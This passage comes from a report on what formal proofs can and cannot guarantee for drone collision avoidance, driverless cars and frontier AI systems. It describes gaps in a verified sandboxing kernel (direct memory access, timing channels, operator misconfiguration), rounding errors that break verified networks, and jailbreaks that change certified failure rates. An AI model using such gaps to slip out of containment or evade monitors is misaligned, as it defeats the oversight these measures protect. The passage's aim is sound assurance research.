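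They also compared their search with simulation. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters at a constant shared altitude, about 17 per batch ended in a near collision, nearly all with a slow drone and a fast intruder. When the vertical separation was shrinking, an average of 0.07 per batch did. In 150 million such simulations, no drone in an unsafe encounter was flying faster than 343 feet per second, so simulation missed the case at 964 feet per second.

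Bak and Tran sampled all speeds equally, but speeds are not equally common in real traffic, so these counts are not accident rates. One unsafe encounter also does not disqualify a system whose design allows some risk. But the second case is worse than a missed warning, because the drone would have been safer without the system.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most network verifiers model networks using exact real arithmetic, but computers round after every operation. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, and 101 when the small numbers are added first. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders.

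Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate a proof. They used image classifiers for which a verifier had reported that no small change to a given image would alter the classification. They darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it, used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification, and added tiny random adjustments. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the arithmetic, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a permitted image that the network classified differently. The fastest implementation, which also had the largest rounding errors, failed in half of its cases. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations around unaltered test images.

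An attacker could exploit this gap, but random inputs would rarely land so close to a boundary. Neither study examined ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error in their own tool but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by running the networks instead of reasoning about their arithmetic, but their result carries over exactly only if the aircraft uses the same arithmetic.

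Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness to slightly larger changes than necessary guarantees nothing when nobody knows how large the numerical error is. A verifier can instead round every limit in the pessimistic direction, or the designers can restrict the network to coarse values that all computers handle identically. Pessimistic rounding is valid only for particular implementations, so the applicant should name the processor and library that the proof assumes. These are part of the network's trusted base, as the compiler is for ordinary code.

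### How large a network researchers can verify

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, which still include the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters.

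The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a tool can prove. Some problems for the large classifier allow a change to only one pixel of one image. The vision transformers in the competition have a more complicated structure, but only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. The team that proposed the transformer problems, which also entered a tool in the competition, made the set deliberately hard by leaving out most problems that a simple method could already solve or where an attack found a counterexample.

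One set of properties comes from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate how long an aircraft part will last. These properties require, for example, that the estimate change little when a few sensor readings are off, and that it move in the right direction as readings change. Most apply only around particular recorded inputs, so even a perfect score would not cover every flight.

The competition's scoring reflects how much damage a false proof can do. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. Even so, one entrant's tool is allowed to report a property as proved when it has only failed to find a violation. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, and language models are far larger than any network in the competition.

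### What the authorities relied on

The main evidence for collision avoidance systems comes from simulation. Engineers build statistical models of how aircraft behave in encounters, use them to simulate many encounters, and compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. For the first neural network version of ACAS Xu, researchers simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and estimated the chance of a near collision at about one in 10,000. That implies about 150 near collisions, enough to estimate the average chance fairly precisely.

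But an average can hide harm. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in near collisions without the system and 100 with it, but 20 of those 100 would have been safe without it. The system cuts near collisions by 90% but also causes 20 new ones. Proofs and searches like Bak and Tran's are good at finding such cases, but finding out how much they matter requires simulation.

The FAA has flown ACAS X prototypes in staged encounters. No affordable number of flights could measure such a small risk, but they can show whether sensors, aircraft and pilots behave as the simulations assume. Monitoring advisories in service checks those assumptions against real traffic. Flight tests and monitoring both matter because accidents can start outside the software. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A proof about the advice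 alone would not have covered that conflict.

A learned component is also difficult to certify because DO-178C has engineers trace code to requirements, and they cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. In 2024, EASA issued guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and show that the trained model performs well on new data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals for AI rules. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International have worked on a matching development standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still a draft in late 2025. Under such rules, a proof could support a claim about robustness within a stated range of inputs, but could not show that the range or the training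 data match real traffic.

### A simple monitor over an unverified controller

Designers can also limit what the learned component can do. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system as it operates and hands control to a simple, verified fallback when safety is in doubt. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, for machines whose main controller is too complex to verify. The monitor may also block a single action without switching to the fallback.

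The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a drone and an intruder are closing at 400 feet per second, the fallback needs 20 seconds to get clear, and the monitor checks once a second. The radar may be wrong by 300 feet. The monitor must then switch when the measured distance is no less than

500 + 300 + 400 × (20 + 1) = 9,200 feet

If the radar first detects the intruder at 8,000 feet, the proof of the monitor's code is still valid, but the fallback starts too late.

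A regulator therefore needs evidence about the sensors' range and errors under the conditions of use. Zheng and colleagues point out that some verified properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden states or future events. A monitor may also receive its description of the scene from another neural network, and if that network misses an object, correct reasoning about the description will not reveal it. Designers often set the switching threshold from tests, so it is an empirical estimate even when the switching code has a proof.

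The fallback also needs its own safety argument, since a fixed-wing drone cannot simply stop as a train can. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe an inspection robot for a nuclear store that slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. They say that slowing down limits the robot's exposure, but it might increase it, since a slower robot spends longer in the radiation. A proof that the robot changes mode at the right reading would not show whether slowing down reduces exposure.

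A shared cause of failure would defeat the design, as it would in Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel system. If the learned controller and the monitor depend on the same radar, proving more about the monitor cannot protect against a radar failure.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also propose connecting monitors to the safety case. If a monitor detects that an assumption about a sensor or control loop no longer holds, the corresponding claim is reopened for review. They have carried out only the design stage so far, so how well this works in operation is unknown.

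### Turning component evidence into a system claim

Zheng and colleagues would connect the components through contracts, which state what each component assumes and what it guarantees. For ACAS Xu, the radar's contract would limit its measurement error. The network's contract would specify its advice for any reading within that error, and the aircraft's contract would specify how soon and how sharply it turns. A proof about the whole loop could then use these guarantees as its assumptions. The network properties that Katz and colleagues checked do not connect to the other components in this way, because nobody had derived them from the loop's requirements.

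Some links will be statistical. Suppose tests show that the radar stays within its error limit on 99.9% of readings, and an encounter involves 100 readings. The chance that at least one reading exceeds the limit could be as high as 10%, so a loop proof that needs all 100 to be within it might not apply to one encounter in ten. Zheng and colleagues therefore want system claims to state these conditions explicitly, and they oppose merging proofs, test results and field data into one confidence score. They describe how to combine such evidence as an unsolved research problem.

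Contracts would also help when a network changes. Retraining an ACAS Xu network to fix the property that failed would alter its weights, so the earlier proofs about it would no longer apply. If the new network met the same contract, engineers could keep the loop proof and redo only the evidence about the network.

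## Automated road vehicles: a proved driving rule and the evidence of miles driven

An automated car shares the road with drivers and pedestrians its designers cannot control. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a mathematical rule for driving among them, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The rule covers planning, the stage at which the car decides what to do. Other parts of the system handle perception.

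RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop others from swerving into it. RSS is modelled on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It expresses five ordinary rules mathematically: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, slow down where you cannot see, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

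### The following distance

The simplest situation is one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may be accelerating during that time. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops.

Let the rear and front cars have speeds v_r and v_f, and let ρ be the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a and then brakes by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max. The safe distance is how far the rear car travels before stopping, minus how far the front car travels:

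d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m while responding, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore about 43 m, or just over two seconds of driving.

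RSS also defines a proper response to a gap that has become too short. The rear car may continue for the response time, within its acceleration limit. It must then brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not move again while the gap is unsafe.

A car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. The proof is by induction over time, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and at that point the car still has room for a proper response, because RSS defines the safe distance to include that room. The car therefore either restores a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the next stretch of driving again begins from a safe gap.

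RSS treats sideways movement similarly. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the proper response is to correct whichever distance became unsafe last. Further definitions cover junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules.

On real roads, some people will not follow the rules. The result for a single careful car is weaker. If nothing is hidden from view, at least one party to any collision must have broken the rules. Where something is hidden, a collision may have no clearly responsible party. For example, the car in front might swerve at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, leaving the car behind too little room to stop.

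These were proofs on paper, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the original rules were not written in a formal logic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a machine-checked proof for the lengthwise direction, using KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. It also extends the proof to Python code, which researchers can compare with a driving simulation.

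The paper proof compares the cars' positions only at the start and after both have stopped. This is enough if b_min is smaller than b_max, a condition that is easy to miss. If we swap the two braking rates in the example, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, yet the rear car would gain about 2.4 m on the front one before its stronger brakes took effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for automated cars because they can brake better than human drivers. Anyone who sets these numbers has to keep b_min below b_max or use a different formula.

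### What the theorem takes for granted

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The front car brakes by no more than 8 m/s² | At 9 m/s², it stops 2.8 m sooner, and the rear car could hit it at 4.7 m/s |
| The rear car can brake by at least 4 m/s² | On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it needs another 58 m to stop |
| Other road users behave reasonably | A car speeds out of a hidden side road faster than the rule allows for |
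| The car perceives its surroundings correctly | It does not respond to a pedestrian it has failed to detect |

Choosing b_max means trading safety against the flow of traffic. If the rear car assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would grow from 43 m to 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such values, because these values determine what one driver may assume about another.

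The assumption about perception is harder to deal with. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in a residential street and a car approaches at 10 m/s. With the same settings as before, the car needs up to 22 m to stop, and RSS adds half a metre in case the pedestrian moves. But the perception software misclassifies the pedestrian as a shadow until the car is 15 m away. Until then, the planning software applies every rule correctly, but as if the road were empty. Even if the car does not accelerate during its response time, it travels 5 m before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 4.5 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply here because its assumption about perception is false.

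RSS accounts for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car. The planning software can identify areas the car's sensors cannot see, so it can slow the car in case someone steps out of one at a speed that is reasonable to expect. It gets no similar warning when the perception software fails to recognise a person in plain view. Neural network verification is of limited help here, because nobody has a formal specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

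### Mobileye's answer: redundant sensors

Mobileye proposes to validate perception separately. Engineers can test perception software on recorded drives, because what the car sees depends only slightly on how it drives. They cannot test planning this way, because other drivers react to what the car does.

The target is no more than one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. To avoid having to record a billion hours, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems that use different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them do. Let p be the probability per hour that one subsystem misses a danger. If two subsystems miss dangers together with probability at most cp², the three possible pairs give at most 3cp². The same calculation applies to "ghosts", or false alarms, which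 can make the car brake hard in front of following traffic. The total is therefore at most

6cp²

If errors are independent, c is 1. With p at 10⁻⁵, the total is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. Testing each subsystem takes on the order of 100,000 hours of recordings, although showing with 99% confidence that p is no higher than 10⁻⁵ would take about 460,000 hours without an error.

The value of c is the weak point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect some independence between sensor failures, but they do not establish a value for c.

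If c were 100, the total would be 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 60 times the target. Two subsystems would then miss the same danger about once in 100 million hours, compared with once in 10 billion if they were independent. In either case, 100,000 hours of recordings would almost certainly contain no joint misses. Butler and Finelli described the same problem in 1993 for programs written by separate teams.

### How many miles would be enough?

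The alternative is to judge the whole car by its driving record, which depends on its perception, brakes and tyres, as well as on other drivers' behaviour. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how much driving this would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a fleet would have to drive

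ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, instead of just putting a limit on it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would match that benchmark. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before cars went on sale, and that regulations would have to adapt as evidence accumulated.

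Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a similar argument to make the case for a formal model, but with a much stricter target. They took the human death rate as one per million hours of driving, about three times the rate Kalra and Paddock used, and asked for a rate a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate at 30 mph would take about 30 billion miles. The thousandfold improvement is also a policy choice, and it accounts for most of the difference between 275 million miles and 30 billion.

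### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those in police records for human drivers in the same cities, and adjusts the comparison for where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected from human drivers (approx.) | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% limits) | Human rate |
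|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

Waymo shows its confidence limits only as bars on a chart. The limits in the table come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, to the approximate counts. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

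That benchmark is uncertain because drivers do not report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The count of three serious-injury crashes may be too low, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

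The size of the reduction also depends on the type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower than expected, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower. The 88 rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its summary does not show whether its vehicle was in front or behind. The following-distance theorem protects a car from hitting the one in front, but not from being hit from behind.

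The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, then judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in that count, the reduction could be between roughly 59% and 75%. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though it had driven few miles there.

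The two analyses measure different outcomes over different periods, so their percentages should differ. Both support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate, but not a similar claim about other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but this does not settle their question about deaths. The figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's most serious category combines deaths with serious injuries. Their benchmark also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

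### What happens to the miles when the software changes

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, whose work on software reliability supplied the formulas for combining proof with tests, made this point in a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo accumulated its miles over several years while expanding to new cities, and its summary breaks the miles down by city but not by software version.

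Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest position, that the count of miles must restart from zero after a change to even one line of the planning software. Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles a month and gets new software every month. A month without a serious injury would show, with 95% confidence, only that the new version's rate is below 0.3 per million miles, a limit higher than the human rate of 0.21. A month is long enough, however, to compare crashes that cause any injury. At Waymo's current rate, the fleet would have about seven in a month, compared with 38 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

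Resetting the count to zero is probably too strict. Earlier versions came from the same developers and share most of their code with the next version, so their record gives some reason to expect it to be good. But that record cannot rule out a new fault, and a company that updates its whole fleet at once exposes every passenger to any such fault.

If a separate monitor, as in runtime assurance, keeps the planning software's commands within the formal limits of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), engineers can replace the planning software without invalidating the proof. An update to the perception software would still need new evidence.

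### The UN rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One of the two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country has to put into effect through its own rulemaking.

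An automated car must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main kinds of evidence the manufacturer must provide. Each kind could address a different gap in an RSS proof.

| Evidence | How it could help with an RSS proof |
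|---|---|
| Safety management system, which auditors check | Show how the manufacturer controls updates and follows up on faults |
| Simulation | Explore rare encounters, if the simulated drivers are realistic |
| Track tests | Measure braking, response time and detection of known objects |
| Road tests | Expose the car to real traffic and weather |
| Safety case | Connect the proof to evidence for its assumptions |
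| In-service monitoring and reporting | Reveal when assumptions fail after approval |

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This approach is sensible for a vehicle that can meet countless traffic situations, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

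UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict one software version's accident rate accurately and still be wrong about the next. If the new version very occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers don't react to it as people would, the simulation will not show the resulting crash. A manufacturer may therefore have to validate its simulator again after changing the planning software.

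Regulators are also still settling parts of the specification. In May 2026, the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed that the term "other road user" should include animals. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the proposal would require a car to respond to insects. The experts agreed to return to the question in July, after the vote.

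### Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States helped develop the Global Technical Regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), but their own systems are very different.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approval in advance. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself only if the vehicle can do so safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company remains responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents.

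In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve driving software before sale, but it can investigate defects and require recalls. Some states also require permits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each participating country must implement the global regulation through its own regulatory process, so the UN vote did not by itself change American law.

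American regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence from cars already on the road. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the number of miles driven. IIHS found that this makes it impossible to calculate crash rates for companies that do not volunteer their mileage, and it considers the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of automated driving. Requiring companies to report miles for each software version would let regulators see whether an update had made the cars worse.

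None of the three systems appears to give specific credit for a formal model such as RSS. The published summaries of the UN rules mention no test that a proof may replace, and the British Act sets a standard for how the vehicle drives without listing acceptable kinds of proof. American federal regulators do not approve driving software in advance, so they have no required tests to waive.

A manufacturer can still include an RSS proof in the safety case that the UN rules require. The proof could support a claim that the planning software keeps a safe distance whenever its information is correct, and might justify running fewer simulations of ordinary following. The manufacturer would also have to justify its choice of b_max, since "competent and careful" does not specify a braking rate. The approval authority would have to decide how much weight to give that claim, with no equivalent of aviation's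 list of objectives that a proof may satisfy.

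## Frontier AI: which parts of the system can be proved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. One such system is a coding agent, a language model that writes programs and runs them on a company's servers. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its commands, the chips that software runs on, and the people and other computers the agent interacts with. Researchers have proved much more about some of these parts than about others.

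| Part | What researchers have proved | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | A kernel of about 10,000 lines meets its specification | Boot code, some drivers, how the operator sets the system up |
| Hardware | Properties of chip designs | Whether the manufactured chip matches the design and keeps working |
| Model weights | Accuracy of toy models; limits on how often a larger model answers one prompt badly | Other prompts, and what counts as a bad answer |
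| Users and environment | Nothing directly | They enter proofs only as assumptions |

### An operating system kernel with a proof

An operating system's kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices. If an agent runs its code in a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer, the kernel has to keep the code there. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers completed their main proof in 2009.

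According to seL4's account of its proofs, the main one shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some versions, a further proof covers the translation into machine code, so users need not trust the compiler. Other proofs show that a program cannot change data without permission, interfere with other programs' access to resources, or read their information.

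These security results depend on how the operator sets up the system. They do not hold, for example, if the operator gives two programs that are meant to be isolated write access to each other's memory. Similarly, if a company connects its agent to the internet by mistake, the kernel will correctly let the agent use the connection.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the trusted base. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, 1,200 lines of boot code and the hardware itself. The developers also had to work out by hand which conditions make the kernel's own use of memory safe, and the proof tool could not check that their list was complete.

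Two of the assumptions matter particularly for AI. The proof assumes that no device writes directly to memory in a way that could damage the kernel. The accelerator chips that run large models normally do access memory directly, so engineers would have to verify the chips' drivers or restrict that access. The proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. A developer who wants to protect model weights from other programs on the same machine would need separate evidence about timing.

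The project reports no violation of the proved properties in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. It has found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code, and in unverified versions for multicore processors and for virtual machines on Intel chips. Data centres rely on both features, so a developer could not assume that the proofs cover the version it needs. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in distributed systems, where the bugs were just outside what the proofs covered.

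seL4's developers also run hundreds of tests on every code change. Some exercise the unverified parts, and others check whether the specification describes what the developers actually intended.

### More proof and more testing at the highest security level

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Their assurance levels run from 1 to 7, and Common Criteria (2022) describes level 7 as suitable for extremely high-risk situations. In practice, level 7 is limited to products with a narrow security function that developers can analyse formally.

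| Evidence | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A model of selected security policies | The same, plus formal descriptions of functions and high-level design |
| Developer's tests | Based on the functional specification and design | Based on these and on the implementation |
| Independent confirmation of those tests | A sample | All of them |
| Independent search for vulnerabilities | Must show resistance to highly capable attackers | The same |

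A developer who moves from level 6 to level 7 therefore has to supply more proof and more testing. In aviation, by contrast, a proof can replace some tests.

In its discussion of certification, the seL4 project points out that level 7 requires formal links only down to the design, and an informal mapping from there to the code is enough. seL4's proof continues down to the machine code, which should make the development requirements easier to satisfy. But development is only one of six classes of evidence, and the level 7 package lists no tests that a deeper proof would replace.

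### What proofs about chips leave open

Even a complete chain of proofs about a processor, which VIPER never had, would not show that the factory followed the design or that a chip will keep working at high temperature. The seL4 project similarly notes that cosmic rays can change a value in memory and invalidate the kernel proof's predictions.

Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic can also invalidate a proof about a neural network, as Jia and Rinard showed for image classifiers. Any proof about a language model's weights would have the same gap unless it accounted for rounding on the accelerator that runs the model.

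### Compact proofs about toy models

Unlike a kernel's code, a network's weights have no programmer who knows what each part is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights what procedure a trained network follows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses such explanations to shorten proofs about a network's accuracy.

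Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 weights. There are nearly 17 million possible inputs, so one way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all of them.

A shorter proof uses the model's structure. The researchers found that the model attends much more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. They also proved that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. This leaves a few hundred thousand cases to check. An even shorter proof groups some of these cases and assumes the worst case for each group.

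| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Group the cases | 70.2% | 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee weakens because the proof has to assume that every part of the model it does not explain behaves as badly as possible.

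That pessimism becomes much more costly in a deeper network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the problem layer by layer. If ε is the error in a simplified description of the network, then

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers the limit is about 10, and after 50 it is about 10¹³. The real errors may largely cancel out, but the proof cannot use this unless somebody can explain why they do.

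Later work has extended the method without solving this problem. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from earlier researchers' explanations of the same kind of network, so attempting the proof was also a good test of those explanations. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzed a layer that earlier explanations of networks for modular addition, or clock arithmetic, had treated as a black box.

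Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general method based on a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of features. The researchers tried it on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, and obtained useful limits within individual layers but none for the whole model. Frontier models are thousands of times larger. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also describes this kind of proof as confined to small models.

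*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) proves narrower statements, such as that a model keeps attending to the same parts of its input when the input changes slightly. Such a proof could support an explanation of how the model works, but a regulator would still need a reason to think this pattern of attention makes the model safe.

Even a proof method that worked on the largest models would need a specification of correct behavior. The task "output the largest number" has one right answer for every input, but nobody has a formula for whether a reply to a distressed user is harmful. Average accuracy is also a poor safety measure, because a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows failure on one input in 20, and those failures might include every request for help with a weapon.

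### Certificates for one prompt

Larger models are easier to verify if the claim covers only one prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's response satisfies a given property, and does so for five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. When a response is complete, a test oracle checks whether it is acceptable. Suppose that at some point in the search the acceptable responses have a total probability of 0.60, the unacceptable ones 0.15 and the unfinished ones 0.25. The probability of an acceptable response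 is then between 0.60 and 0.85. Researchers can stop the search at any time and still have valid bounds.

Proving a prompt risky this way is easier than proving it safe. If the standard is 99.9% acceptable responses, finding bad responses with a total probability just above 0.1% proves that the prompt fails. To prove that it passes, the tool has to find acceptable responses with a total probability of 99.9%, which is hard when the model can phrase a long answer in so many ways.

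The oracle is part of the trusted base. Wadhwa and colleagues allow it to be anything from a search for forbidden text to another language model, provided it always gives the same verdict on the same response. If the oracle detects only some kinds of insecure code, the calculated probability covers only those kinds. The limits hold only for the model's original probabilities, so an operator who changes the sampling settings needs a new calculation.

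### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

Users type an enormous variety of prompts, so researchers sample them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for defining a distribution of prompts. A program might describe a set of related questions and the rules for combining them into conversations. The certifier draws independent samples from the distribution, counts the acceptable outcomes, and calculates an interval for the true probability of an acceptable outcome at a chosen confidence level.

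This is statistical testing, as with the infusion pump. A thousand sampled conversations without a failure would support the claim that the failure probability is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The formal element is the exact definition of what the researchers sampled, which a regulator can inspect and another laboratory can reuse. Counting each conversation as one sample also avoids wrongly treating the replies within it as independent.

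Both groups have used certificates mainly to expose problems. Chaudhary and colleagues found that one model that interprets images gives safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenarios with right turns in the rain. Wadhwa and colleagues combined their per-prompt limits with random sampling and found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky for every model on every task.

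A certificate holds only for its stated distribution of prompts because the failure rate depends on how often difficult prompts occur. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a jailbreak, a wording that can defeat the model's safety training, and the jailbreak works half the time. If the model never fails otherwise, it fails on one prompt in 20,000. If somebody then publishes the jailbreak and one prompt in ten soon contains it, the model fails on one prompt in 20, although its weights have not changed. The certificate is still correct for the old mixture of prompts, but the regulator cannot rely on it for the new one.

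A guarantee proved for one distribution of prompts may not hold for another. Engineers have the same difficulty when they move a pump to another hospital ward, but a model also faces attackers who search for prompts that make it fail. A developer could certify the model on several distributions, including hostile ones, and monitor whether real prompts resemble any of them. Attackers can still invent a prompt outside all of these distributions.

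### Theorems about debate

Another approach is to prove something about how developers train a model. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who rewards the winner. They hoped a person would find it easier to judge the argument than to answer the question.

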